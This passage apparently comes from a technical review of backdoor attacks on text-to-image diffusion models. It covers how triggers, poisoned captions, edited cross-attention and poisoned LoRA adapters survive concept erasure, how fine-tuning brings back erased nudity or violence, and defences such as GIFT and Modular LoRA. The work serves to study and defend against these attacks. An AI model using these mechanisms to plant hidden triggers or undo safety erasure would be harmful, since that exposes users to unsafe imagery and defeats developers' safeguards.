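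| Personalisation | A new word's vector, or the denoising network | Control of fine-tuning and one or a few pictures | New-entry version more effective |
| BadBlocks | Selected upsampling layers | Control of fine-tuning and captioned pictures | 99.82% to 99.97% success |
| SemBD | Key and value matrices | The model's weights and paraphrases of the trigger and a target description | 99.7% to 100% success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

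These results come from different targets and judges, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran five of the attacks in one comparison. They also measured LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look. The clean model's score of 0 is the reference, and a higher score means a larger visible change on clean prompts.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
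| Clean | Not applicable | 24.49 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling | 97.56% | 24.81 | 0.18 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 24.21 | 0.19 |
| BadT2I | 53.60% | 24.43 | 0.23 |
| Personalisation | 74.50% | 24.43 | 0.47 |
| SemBD | 100% | 23.83 | 0.33 |

BadT2I did worse here than in its developers' own tests, which shows how much the set-up matters. SemBD's designers ran this comparison, so they had an interest in the result.

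The last two columns, FID and LPIPS, give conflicting results on stealth. Personalisation left FID almost unchanged and SemBD slightly improved it, but these two attacks changed the pictures for clean prompts the most as measured by LPIPS. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss changes to individual ones.

### Semantic drift beyond the trigger

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) looked for damage to images generated from prompts that contain no trigger. They concentrated on the version of Rickrolling that changes an attribute. Their poisoned encoder was meant to make pictures black and white when the trigger was present, but it also interfered with ordinary requests for that style. Without the trigger, a prompt for a black-and-white photo of a cat produced a colour picture.

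They measured the change in a prompt's vector, which they call semantic drift, as

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the clean and backdoored encoders. Prompts related to the black-and-white target had 9.43 times the average drift of unrelated prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurred style and 1.50 when the target was a dog.

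Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to two competing aims in training, which are to pull triggered prompts towards the target and to hold clean prompts in place. The target's own vector moves little, but nearby vectors shift to make room for the triggered prompts. Prompts with slightly different wording can therefore drift by very different amounts.

The pictures also matched their prompts less well, as measured by a separate, clean CLIP model. Earlier results had shown the average score falling only from about 0.30 to 0.28, but scores for some prompts related to the black-and-white target fell by 0.10, or about a third. The difference between related and unrelated prompts was statistically significant.

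For the dog target, the average loss did not differ significantly between related and unrelated prompts. The evidence from the worst cases, which Chen and Zhu emphasise, is also weak. At the 5% mark, related prompts lost 0.0261 and unrelated ones 0.0229, while at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts lost slightly more. The study therefore gives good evidence of damage around styles but much less evidence of damage around objects.

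This weakens claims that a backdoored encoder matches the clean one whenever the trigger is absent. Standard tests use everyday captions, and few of them include the attacker's chosen style. If one caption in 100 is close to the target and its score falls by a third, the average falls by only about 0.3%.

Users may still not notice the attack. Someone who asks for a black-and-white photo and gets a colour one could easily take it for one of the model's usual mistakes. An investigator with a clean copy can compare vectors directly, but has to choose test prompts close to a target they don't know.

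Drift also differs from accidental activation. In the black-and-white case, drift stopped the model from producing the style when users asked for it, but did not spread the style to unrelated prompts. With a sexual target, the same mechanism might disrupt the output for other prompts about bodies or clothing, but this experiment does not show that it would put sexual pictures into everyday scenes.

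The finding does not cover all backdoors either. Chen and Zhu tested Textual Inversion, which adds one vector and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, and found little damage to the results of other prompts. They did not test attacks on the denoising network.

### Harmless stand-ins and unsafe pictures

The success rates above don't measure how often the attacks produced sexual or violent pictures. Struppek and colleagues deliberately kept their examples inoffensive. Zhai and colleagues used pasted pictures, swapped animals and vehicles, and artistic styles. Examples from Huang and colleagues include a dog breed and a backpack, and Wang and colleagues turned stop signs into speed limit signs. The tests of BadBlocks and SemBD measured only whether pictures matched a chosen target.

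Lin and colleagues list object replacement, style changes and inserted patches among the usual targets of backdoors in generators. Such targets are easier to score than unsafe images and do not expose researchers to disturbing material. Success with them is good evidence that an attacker can control the picture, because the attacks treat all targets the same way. For example, EvilEdit's formula works on the target's vector, whether the target is a traffic sign or a wound.

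Struppek and colleagues used Rickrolling defensively, which gives more direct evidence about sexual content. They redirected words associated with nudity to an empty description, and the model stopped producing explicit pictures for those words. Changing the encoder can therefore control whether a model draws nudity. However, they illustrated the effect without giving a success rate, and they note that other words, such as those for taking a shower, might still lead to nudity.

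What the model can already draw partly determines whether an unsafe target would work as well as a harmless one. Rickrolling, EvilEdit and SemBD redirect a prompt to content the model can already produce. Struppek and colleagues point out that these attacks have little to redirect to if the developer has successfully filtered the target content from the training data. DreamBooth and BadBlocks train the denoising network on target pictures, so an attacker could use them to add content that the model lacked.

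The attack may also be harder when the target differs more from what the prompt describes. In the meme experiment, a target close to the original word needed fewer poisoned pairs. Dogs and cats share fur, four legs and typical backgrounds, whereas an everyday scene and a violent one may share very little. A success rate for swapping dogs and cats could therefore overstate what the same training would achieve with a violent target. However, Rickrolling completely replaced pictures with unrelated ones, which suggests that a large difference is not always an obstacle.

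## Experiments that fine-tune an erased model until removed content returns

Retraining a model on filtered data is expensive, so many developers try to remove unwanted content from a finished model by concept erasure. An erased model that is safe at release may become unsafe later, because people who download it often fine-tune it for their own purposes. Researchers have imitated this fine-tuning to measure how much of the removed content returns.

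### How ESD, UCE and MACE work

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods, three of which recur throughout this research. The first, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, retrains the denoising network so that a concept's name steers the picture away from the concept. A frozen copy of the original network, $\epsilon_0$, estimates the noise twice, once with the concept $c$ as the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the word normally steers the picture, and the training target reverses it:

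$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The developer chooses the strength $\eta$. At zero, the network learns to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, uses nearly the same calculation as the EvilEdit backdoor, for the opposite purpose. It replaces each key or value matrix $W$ in cross-attention with the matrix $W^{*}$ that minimises

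$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W^{*}c_i - W c_i'\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W^{*}c_j - W c_j\rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the set of concepts to erase, $c_i'$ is a harmless replacement for concept $c_i$, and $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve. A celebrity's name might then produce the keys and values of "a person". Like EvilEdit, UCE needs no gradual training.

Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) combines an edit of this kind with training. A text encoder processes the prompt as a whole, so the vectors of words near the unwanted concept also carry traces of it. MACE edits cross-attention so that these vectors have the effect they would have if the prompt had named a broader category instead. It then trains LoRA adapters to suppress attention to the concept in the picture.

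### Deleted knowledge or a blocked route

All three methods change how a model responds to certain words, which does not guarantee that it has lost the ability to draw what the words describe. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) write the usual goal of erasure as

$$p_\theta(x \in X_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{\text{target}}$$

where $X_{\text{target}}$ is the set of unwanted pictures and $C_{\text{target}}$ a limited set of prompts. The condition says nothing about other prompts, or about the same model after a small change to its weights. If a small change brings the concept back, they argue, the method had only suppressed it. The difficulty with this criterion is that fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew, so a test has to distinguish recovery from new learning.

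Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to remove ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their reversal test turns suppression round: it trains the erased model to steer towards the concept instead of away from it. In a second test, they used DreamBooth to teach the model the concept again from a few pictures. An image classifier then measured how often the objects appeared:

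| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversal | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Results varied widely between objects. After UCE and reversal, the rate for the tench, a fish, was only 4.5%, compared with 68% in the original model. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of pictures after UCE had supposedly removed them, and DreamBooth lowered that rate to 15%. The paper's text gives the average for UCE after reversal as 59.03%, but the ten individual results average 48.80%.

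Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods leave the model's representations of a concept largely intact. Their tests support this less firmly than the recovery rates suggest. DreamBooth supplies new pictures of the removed object, so some of what returns may be newly learned. The paper is unclear about which network supplies the training target in the reversal test. A network from which ESD has successfully erased churches steers away from them when the prompt mentions one, so reinforcing its own steering should push it further away. The almost complete recovery makes more sense if the unedited original supplied the target, but in that case the erased model learned what to draw from the original. Running the same procedure on a model that had never learned the concept would have provided a useful comparison.

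### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures gives better evidence that the model still held the removed content, because those pictures cannot teach it that content. Such fine-tuning also matters most to ordinary users, who may unintentionally weaken a safeguard.

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used ESD to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on three collections of cartoon pictures. They checked by hand that none showed exposed bodies. For prompts that asked for nudity or hinted at it, the share of pictures with exposed body parts was 56.5% in the original model and 11.5% after ESD. It rose to 17.8% after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, 24.3% after Naruto pictures, and 40.0% after a collection the researchers chose because it was close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. In a separate test, ESD lowered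 the share of pictures with violent or otherwise harmful content from 82.0% to 46.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to an average of 65.3%.

The unsafe pictures returned before the model had fully learned the cartoon style. To see what it had learned, Kim and colleagues put the erasure in one LoRA adapter and the cartoon training in another. Subtracting the cartoon adapter from the original model made it produce less nudity, even for explicit prompts, so the adapter had apparently learned to undo the erasure.

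Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a highly simplified denoiser that suggests why this happens. It consists of one matrix $W$, which estimates the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, a mixture of a picture $x_0$ and the noise. Erasure removes everything that $W$ does in a set of directions $C$, so that $P_C W = 0$, where $P_C$ is the projection onto those directions. In this model, the part of the squared-error gradient that lies in $C$ is

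$$P_C\nabla_W L = 2P_C\big(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big) = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of $x_t$ and $I$ the identity matrix. The result is not zero, whatever pictures the training set contains. A denoiser that ignores some directions estimates the noise badly there, and ordinary training corrects the error by bringing those directions back into use. Suriyakumar and colleagues add a measure of how far the erased directions overlap with those in which the new data changes the weights, and conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. Real networks are not linear, however, and the equation does not show that the old content returns along with the directions.

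Their experiments show that the method of erasure makes a large difference. They fine-tuned each erased model on a random selection of related material, such as other celebrities, and measured how often the removed content appeared:

| Removed content | ESD, before and after fine-tuning | UCE, before and after | MACE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 14.4%, 95.0% | 0.1%, 0.4% | 4.2%, 39.1% |
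| Three kinds of object | 19.2%, 99.0% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 4.5%, 3.3% |
| Unsafe content | 54.7%, 84.0% | 64.9%, 67.0% | 27.5%, 31.9% |

UCE was the most stable, but almost two thirds of its pictures were unsafe even before the fine-tuning, so it had little protection against unsafe content to lose. The researchers note that an edit to cross-attention works well for a concept tied to particular words, such as a name. Violence and hate are more abstract, and a prompt can describe them in many ways.

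Most of these tests used prompts that asked for the removed content, so they show that a safeguard failed, not that everyday prompts became dangerous. But after the fine-tuning, some models also drew an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as a car when asked for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this with ESD, UCE, MACE and a fourth method, SDD, in at least one of two experiments. Cars and airplanes are both vehicles, and the researchers did not report the same effect for unsafe content, so it is unclear whether a harmless prompt could bring back erased nudity.

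He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, asked people to judge the pictures. They removed unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE and fine-tuned it on cartoon pictures in three ways: by adjusting all the weights, with LoRA, and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. They then tried 50 prompts from the I2P benchmark:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out by the safety checker |
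|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The counts are small, and the blacked-out pictures make them uncertain. If all of those were unsafe, the total after UCE would be 9, compared with 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, so only LoRA would still show an increase.

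That increase in unsafe pictures occurred without any change to the matrices UCE had edited, because He and colleagues applied LoRA only to the text encoder. This is consistent with UCE blocking a route to the unsafe content. UCE changes the response to particular vectors, and an altered encoder can turn the same prompt into different vectors that the edit does not cover. With only 50 prompts, the result supports this explanation but does not establish it.

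He and colleagues point out that the fragility of model edits could also be useful, since fine-tuning might remove a malicious one. But backdoors planted with EvilEdit and BadT2I both survived further fine-tuning in tests by the developers of each attack.

### What SPQR adds

The largest comparison comes from Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark that covers 11 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The name stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so that a method cannot compensate for one very low score with three high ones. The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless captioned pictures and tested them with prompts meant to produce unsafe ones. They define robustness as

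$$R = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the change in a model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning. On everyday photographs, the best result was 0.980 for RECE, a refinement of UCE. UCE itself scored 0.942, ESD 0.684 and MACE 0.657. At the bottom were AdvUnlearn, with 0.159, and FMN, with 0.149. The order depended on the data. After fine-tuning on captions in four other languages, MACE had the highest average, 0.756, while UCE fell to 0.571 and ESD to 0.291.

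These scores are hard to interpret as amounts of change. By the formula, 0.5 means no change, so ESD's 0.684 would mean that fine-tuning on everyday photographs made the model slightly safer. If harmfulness is a percentage, as in the benchmark's safety score, even 0.149 corresponds to a rise of less than two percentage points, which does not match the collapse of safety that Alam and colleagues describe. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the methods, which is also what the researchers emphasize.

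Image quality, measured by FID, improved for all 11 methods after fine-tuning, by 4.9 points for ESD, and pictures matched their prompts as well as before or better. A company that checks only the quality of a customised model's pictures would have no reason to suspect that the model's safeguards had weakened.

### Fine-tuning data seeded with unsafe pictures

An attacker could also slip unsafe pictures into a fine-tuning set that otherwise looks harmless. None of the experiments described here tests this directly on an erased model. The closest is Kim and colleagues' experiment with a borderline collection, which brought back more nudity than their other two collections but contained no exposed bodies and had no hidden purpose. Alam and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who knows what a developer has erased chooses innocent-looking pictures that resemble it. Because such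 pictures contain nothing explicit, they could pass a filter for explicit content.

Other results suggest that seeding would work. Harmless pictures alone can weaken an erasure, and the meme experiment needed only a few pairs to attach unwanted content to a word. An erased model would likely relearn nudity faster from data that includes some. These results don't show how small the unsafe share could be, whether the dataset's owner would notice it, or whether the content would return for harmless prompts or only for explicit ones. The answers probably depend on the captions. Accurately captioned nudes would mainly restore the response to requests for nudity, whereas dirty-label data could attach nudity to an ordinary word.

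### Openly malicious retraining

Someone who doesn't need to hide the attempt can try to restore removed content by training directly on examples of it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests this with Van Gogh's style. The researchers froze six erased models and trained new LoRA adapters on Van Gogh-style pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the erasure rate, which falls as a detector finds the style more often. It ended between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, UCE and two other methods. The rate for the paper's own method, CeFlune, fell from 99% to 0%, which the researchers present as potentially useful if the reason for an erasure no longer applies. AdvUnlearn kept the highest rate, which fell from 92% to 72.5%.

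AdvUnlearn's result in the Van Gogh test contrasts with its second-to-last place in SPQR. The Van Gogh test concerned a painter's style, while SPQR concerned unsafe content and used different training data, so resistance to one kind of relearning may not predict resistance to another. The Van Gogh test supplied examples of the style, so it measures how easily an attacker can restore a concept, not whether the erased weights still contained it.

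If a few minutes of training restore nudity, a developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on erasure to stop a determined user. Whether the content was dormant or learned afresh may matter little in that case. It matters more when someone undoes the erasure by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless pictures can only bring back content that the model still retains.

### Defences against relearning

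Kim and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the accidental case, which they call Modular LoRA. The developer stores the erasure in a separate adapter, removes it while training the new style, and puts it back afterwards:

$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the erasure and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$ is the new style. Because the erasure is absent during training, the style adapter cannot learn to cancel it. After fine-tuning this way, an average of 6.1% of the ESD model's pictures showed exposed body parts, compared with 17.1% with an ordinary LoRA adapter. The method relies on the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model, so it doesn't protect against someone who leaves the safety adapter out.

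Immunisation is meant for uncooperative users. It alters a model before release so that later attempts to teach it a harmful concept fail. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two training tasks. One is the ordinary loss on safe pictures, which preserves the model's usefulness. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

$$L_{\text{immunize}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_m) - \epsilon\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_j \text{MSE}(h_j, n_j)$$

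where $c_m$ is the harmful concept, $h_j$ the output of layer $j$, $n_j$ random numbers with the same mean and variance, MSE the mean squared difference and $\beta$ a weight. The minus sign in the first term reverses normal training and rewards bad estimates of the noise. On its own, this could leave useful information about the concept in the intermediate layers, from which an attacker might rebuild it. The second term is there to replace that information with noise.

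Abdalla and colleagues compared GIFT with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they retrained the models on Van Gogh's style, the ESD model quickly recovered it. The GIFT model at first produced only noise. Later it produced close copies of the training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. In the test with sexual content, the ESD model again relearned the content quickly, while the GIFT model produced noisy or failed pictures. The evidence for sexual content is mainly sample pictures from a small dataset, with no success rate reported.

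GIFT hindered legitimate users less than IMMA, which blocked harmful concepts but also badly damaged the model's ability to learn harmless ones. Models with GIFT scored close to an unprotected model on harmless objects. The researchers acknowledge that quality may still suffer when safe and unsafe pictures look alike. GIFT also handles only one concept at a time and needs a representative set of harmful pictures, so anyone who cannot lawfully hold abuse imagery cannot use it directly against that imagery.

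Abdalla and colleagues attacked GIFT with DreamBooth and LoRA, and it resisted both without being prepared specifically for either. But they did not test an attacker who uses knowledge of how GIFT works to adapt to it. For sexual content, the defender's and the attacker's pictures also came from the same collection, which favours the defender. The researchers expect that more sophisticated methods could get around GIFT. An attacker can also avoid the defence by starting from an unprotected copy of the model, if one is still in circulation.

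Work on erasure still focuses on prompts. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain the text encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish its vectors for unsafe prompts from those for similar safe ones. They report strong resistance to prompts that attackers have optimised to bring the concept back. Their definition of complete erasure covers only what the edited model produces from a given set of prompts, so it does not account for later retraining. TEA also leaves the denoising network unchanged, so that network can still generate whatever it could before if it receives different vectors.

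## Experiments that plant a backdoor before concept erasure

An attacker who expects a developer to erase a concept can prepare a way around the erasure. Braun and colleagues call this an erasure evasion backdoor. They posted their experiments in 2025, and an expanded version appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### The order of events

An attacker links a trigger to a concept, such as nudity or a particular person's face, by altering the weights of a public model or by planting captioned pictures that someone else later uses for training. A developer then erases the concept from the model and finds that prompts naming it no longer work, but the trigger can still make the model generate it.

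To plant a backdoor before erasure, the attacker must guess what the developer will erase. Nudity is easy to guess, but the face of someone who is not famous would be much harder. The attack also requires the developer to start from a model or dataset that the attacker could access.

The 2025 version of the paper assumes that the person typing the trigger knows what it does. The main tests used a meaningless string of letters that nobody would type by chance, so they provide little evidence about accidental exposure. But before any erasure, a number, an emoji and an invented name worked about as well as triggers, with the target celebrity appearing in 83% to 86% of pictures. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that looks more ordinary.

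### Four ways to plant the link

Braun and colleagues compared four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- **Poisoned data.** The attacker publishes pictures of the target with captions that contain the trigger. These made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the attacker had no access to the model.
- **A changed text encoder.** This attack uses Rickrolling to give the trigger the target's vector.
- **Changed cross-attention.** This attack uses EvilEdit to give the trigger the target's keys and values.
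- **Changes throughout the denoising network.** The researchers designed this "deep" attack themselves.

The deep attack trains the network against a frozen copy of the original, using three losses. The trigger loss makes the altered network respond to the trigger as the original responds to the target's name. The retention loss preserves its responses to selected other concepts. The quality loss preserves its response to the empty prompt, which the generator uses as a reference when it strengthens the influence of the user's words.

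The last two losses help the attack work as well as hide it. Removing the quality loss worsened FID from about 40 to 59, and removing the retention loss reduced the trigger's success rate before erasure from about 91% to 24%. The researchers think these losses help confine the changes to the trigger.

Before erasure, the four attacks succeeded in 74% to 92% of attempts. FID stayed close to the clean model's score or improved. Poisoned data did the most visible damage. With it, a face classifier recognised only 77.0% of the pictures of other celebrities, compared with 91.6% for the clean model.

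### Celebrities and objects

The researchers then applied six erasure methods. ESD, UCE and MACE are the standard methods described earlier. RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn are meant to prevent the erased concept from being recovered. Each repeatedly searches for inputs that still produce the concept and erases those too.

The celebrity test covered ten people, and the object test covered categories such as birds and ships. The trigger replaced the target's name in the prompt, so only the trigger identified the target. Each cell below gives the success rate after erasure, first for celebrities and then for objects. The averages are unweighted means of the six results.

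| Erasure method | Poisoned data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Deep attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 37.8%, 83.8% | 0.0%, 9.8% | 68.9%, 92.0% | 82.5%, 94.2% |
| ESD | 20.8%, 47.7% | 0.0%, 8.5% | 15.6%, 38.0% | 55.0%, 70.8% |
| MACE | 43.7%, 64.5% | 9.9%, 13.0% | 0.0%, 74.4% | 49.2%, 73.5% |
| RECE | 80.2%, 92.7% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 0.0%, 6.3% | 79.7%, 94.4% |
| Receler | 36.3%, 39.1% | 0.1%, 11.9% | 0.1%, 11.7% | 19.0%, 34.9% |
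| AdvUnlearn | 0.3%, 28.4% | 44.1%, 82.8% | 7.7%, 44.1% | 57.1%, 61.6% |
| Average | 36.5%, 59.4% | 9.1%, 23.0% | 15.4%, 44.4% | 57.1%, 71.6% |

The two numbers in each cell have different baselines. The face classifier can recognize 2,300 people, and it never identified the target when the researchers gave the trigger to a clean erased model. The object classifier always picks one of ten labels, so a meaningless string scores 10% on average. Most of the object results for the text encoder attack are therefore no better than chance.

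A developer who tested only the celebrity's name would usually have thought the erasure had worked. After the deep attack, the name produced the right face in at most 8.8% of pictures. The attack that used poisoned data was easier to notice in one case, because the name still produced the right face in 24.0% of pictures after erasure with MACE.

Receler resisted the deep attack best, but it badly damaged the model. Even without poisoning, it reduced the recognition rate for other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%. AdvUnlearn preserved those faces and almost completely removed the celebrity backdoor planted through data, but the deep attack still succeeded against it more than half the time.

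The data result matters because the attacker needs so little access. But it applies to fine-tuning, where 1% may be a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, compared with about 58 million in a collection the size of LAION-5B. The researchers expect that poisoning during pretraining would create a stronger backdoor, but they did not test this because of the computing required.

### Why erasure misses the planted route

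Erasure starts from what the developer knows about a concept, usually its name and related words. A simplified version of UCE shows how a trigger can escape. Suppose that the attacker has changed a key or value matrix $W$ so that the trigger's vector $t$ gives the same result as the target's vector $c_e$, that is, $Wt = Wc_e$. The developer then redirects $c_e$ to a harmless concept $c_a$, using the formula given earlier for EvilEdit. For the new matrix $W^{*}$, the trigger gives

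$$W^{*}t = Wc_e + W(c_a - c_e)\,\frac{c_e^{T}t}{\lVert c_e\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The second term is the correction. If the two vectors don't overlap, it is zero and the trigger still produces the keys and values of the erased concept. This fits the high success of the cross-attention attack against UCE.

The same equation explains why attacking the text encoder usually fails. The attack gives the trigger the same vector as the target, so $t$ equals $c_e$ and the trigger receives the full correction when the developer blocks that vector in the denoising network. AdvUnlearn is the exception because it retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network can still draw the target. The trigger can still produce the target if the retraining changed only how the encoder responds to the target's known names.

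From such cases, Braun and colleagues conclude that an attack works especially well when it alters the same component as the erasure. RECE is an exception. Like UCE, it edits cross-attention, but it also searches for any vector that still produces the target's original keys and values. The trigger from the cross-attention attack is such a vector, and RECE removed it.

The deep attack trains the whole network to give the right noise estimates for the trigger, so it does not need matching keys and values. This probably explains why RECE stopped the cross-attention attack but did little against the deep one. Receler searches for inputs that give matching noise estimates, so it is better able to find the deep trigger. Training the deep attack for longer made it less effective against Receler, perhaps because a stronger link is easier for the search to find.

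Erased concepts can sometimes be recovered even when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with specially constructed prompts or particular starting noise. It also finds that a prompt that looks safe in one test may reproduce the concept when run again with different, ordinary random noise. This cannot explain the celebrity results, because the trigger never worked on erased models without the backdoor.

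### Explicit content as a ratio

For sexual content, Braun and colleagues used the 931 prompts in I2P's sexual category and put the trigger in front of each one. A classifier then counted exposed body parts. The baseline is the count for a clean model after the same erasure:

| Erasure method | Baseline | Poisoned data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Deep attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
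| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 104 | 235 | 503 |

The paper's headline figure of a sixteenfold increase comes from RECE, where the number of exposed body parts detected rose from 52 to 819. This figure is a ratio of counts, not an attack success rate. One picture can contain several exposed body parts, so the counts do not show how many pictures were explicit. A low baseline also makes the ratio larger. The deep attack produced more detections after UCE than after RECE, but the increase was only elevenfold because UCE had left more nudity to begin with.

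On average, the deep attack raised the count about sevenfold. Its weakest result was against AdvUnlearn, where the count doubled but rose by only 20. Poisoned data increased the count about sixfold after RECE and roughly doubled the average count. After ESD and AdvUnlearn, the models with poisoned data produced less nudity than the clean ones, which surprised the researchers.

These figures also depend on the set-up. The 2025 version, which covered five erasure methods, reported an average increase of 2.9 times for the deep attack and a maximum increase of about nine times across all attacks.

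All the prompts came from a collection chosen for sexual themes, so the test shows only that poisoning can undermine an erasure when the rest of the prompt already points towards sexual content. It does not show that the trigger would put nudity into a picture of a cat. The counts include no results for poisoned models prompted without the trigger, so they don't separate the trigger's effect from a general weakening of the erasure. An attacker who relies on planted data also faces a bigger obstacle from explicit-content filters here than in the celebrity test, where the planted pictures can be ordinary portraits.

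### Other models and several triggers

Braun and colleagues repeated the celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where only the erasure methods UCE, ESD and RECE worked properly. The deep attack succeeded in 86.8% of attempts against UCE, 71.3% against ESD and 91.2% against RECE. Data poisoning succeeded in 75.1% of attempts against RECE but only 15.6% against UCE and 10.0% against ESD. The deep attack also survived erasure best in a smaller test with sexual prompts on FLUX, a newer model with a different design.

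On Stable Diffusion 2.1, some attacks noticeably weakened the erasure of the celebrity's own name. After RECE, the name produced the right face in 0.4% of pictures from the clean model and 34.0% from the model with the deep backdoor. After ESD, the rate was 13.4% for the clean model and 56.0% for the model with a poisoned text encoder. A developer who saw this might suspect poisoning, or might assume that the erasure needed to be stronger.

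An attacker can also plant several triggers. When three triggers pointed to the same person, all of them survived erasure to some extent, but MACE and RECE became less effective at erasing the person's name, which could expose the attack. When the researchers planted five triggers for five different people, two worked poorly even before erasure. MACE cut the success rate of one of the others from 87.6% to 0.4% but left another largely intact. The researchers could not explain the difference.

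Erasing more aggressively can suppress the trigger, but it also makes other celebrities less recognizable. In a separate test that followed Receler's erasure step by step, the deep trigger still worked about half the time when the celebrity's name had stopped working. Further erasure suppressed the trigger, but recognition of other celebrities fell below 80%. Erasing five people with RECE and Receler reduced that recognition to 20% and 16.4% respectively, even on a clean model.

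### Proposed remedies and a stress test

One proposed remedy is to compare the suspect model's weights with those of a clean reference. The researchers used WeightWatcher, a tool for finding unusual patterns in weight matrices. The cross-attention attack left strong traces, but the text encoder and deep attacks were harder to spot because they change the weights gradually. A developer who has a clean copy of the same model could avoid the backdoor by erasing the concept from that copy. The comparison is more useful for a customised model that has no clean equivalent, but legitimate fine-tuning has also changed that model's weights.

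A defender can also monitor the network's internal activity while it generates a picture. The researchers tested one such detector, T2IShield, on the deep attack on celebrities. Its AUC was about 90%, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen trigger prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about nine times in ten. False alarms could still outnumber correct detections if trigger prompts are rare.

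Developers of erasure methods can also use the attack to test their work. They can plant a known trigger in a test model, erase the concept and check whether the trigger still works. If it does, the erased model can still draw the concept. Braun and colleagues argue that this test helps distinguish a method that removes a concept from one that only blocks the obvious ways to request it.

A failed trigger is harder to interpret, because the erasure method may have removed the concept or may have broken only that particular link and left others. Results vary so much between attacks that testing only one kind of backdoor would be misleading. RECE stopped the cross-attention attack on celebrities completely but let the deep attack through in almost 80% of attempts. The researchers left for later work safety methods that train a model to avoid unsafe pictures without relying on the words in the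 prompt. These methods might block a backdoor even if its trigger is unknown, but only if their training covers the kinds of pictures the backdoor produces.

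## Field tests of LoRA adapters and merged models

An attacker who poisons an adapter does not have to get people to download a whole altered model. Two attacks published in 2026 hide unsafe pictures in adapters. *When LoRA Betrays* presents MasqLoRA. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues describe PoisonLoRA, which they also tested on two working platforms.

### How people share adapters

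On Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese platform, people choose adapters largely by preview pictures, descriptions, ratings and download counts. A Civitai page also lists a recommended strength for the adapter. Users often load an adapter onto a different checkpoint from the one it was made for, or merge it with others and upload the result. Chen and colleagues cite a Civitai search for merged adapters that returned 20,802 results. One adapter in their tests, for an oil-painting style, had 1.1 million downloads.

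According to Chen and colleagues, the platforms' automated scanners and human reviewers focus on preview pictures and text. Civitai and Liblib also compare file hashes, but only to catch people who repost someone else's model. Neither platform inspects the weights for hidden behaviour.

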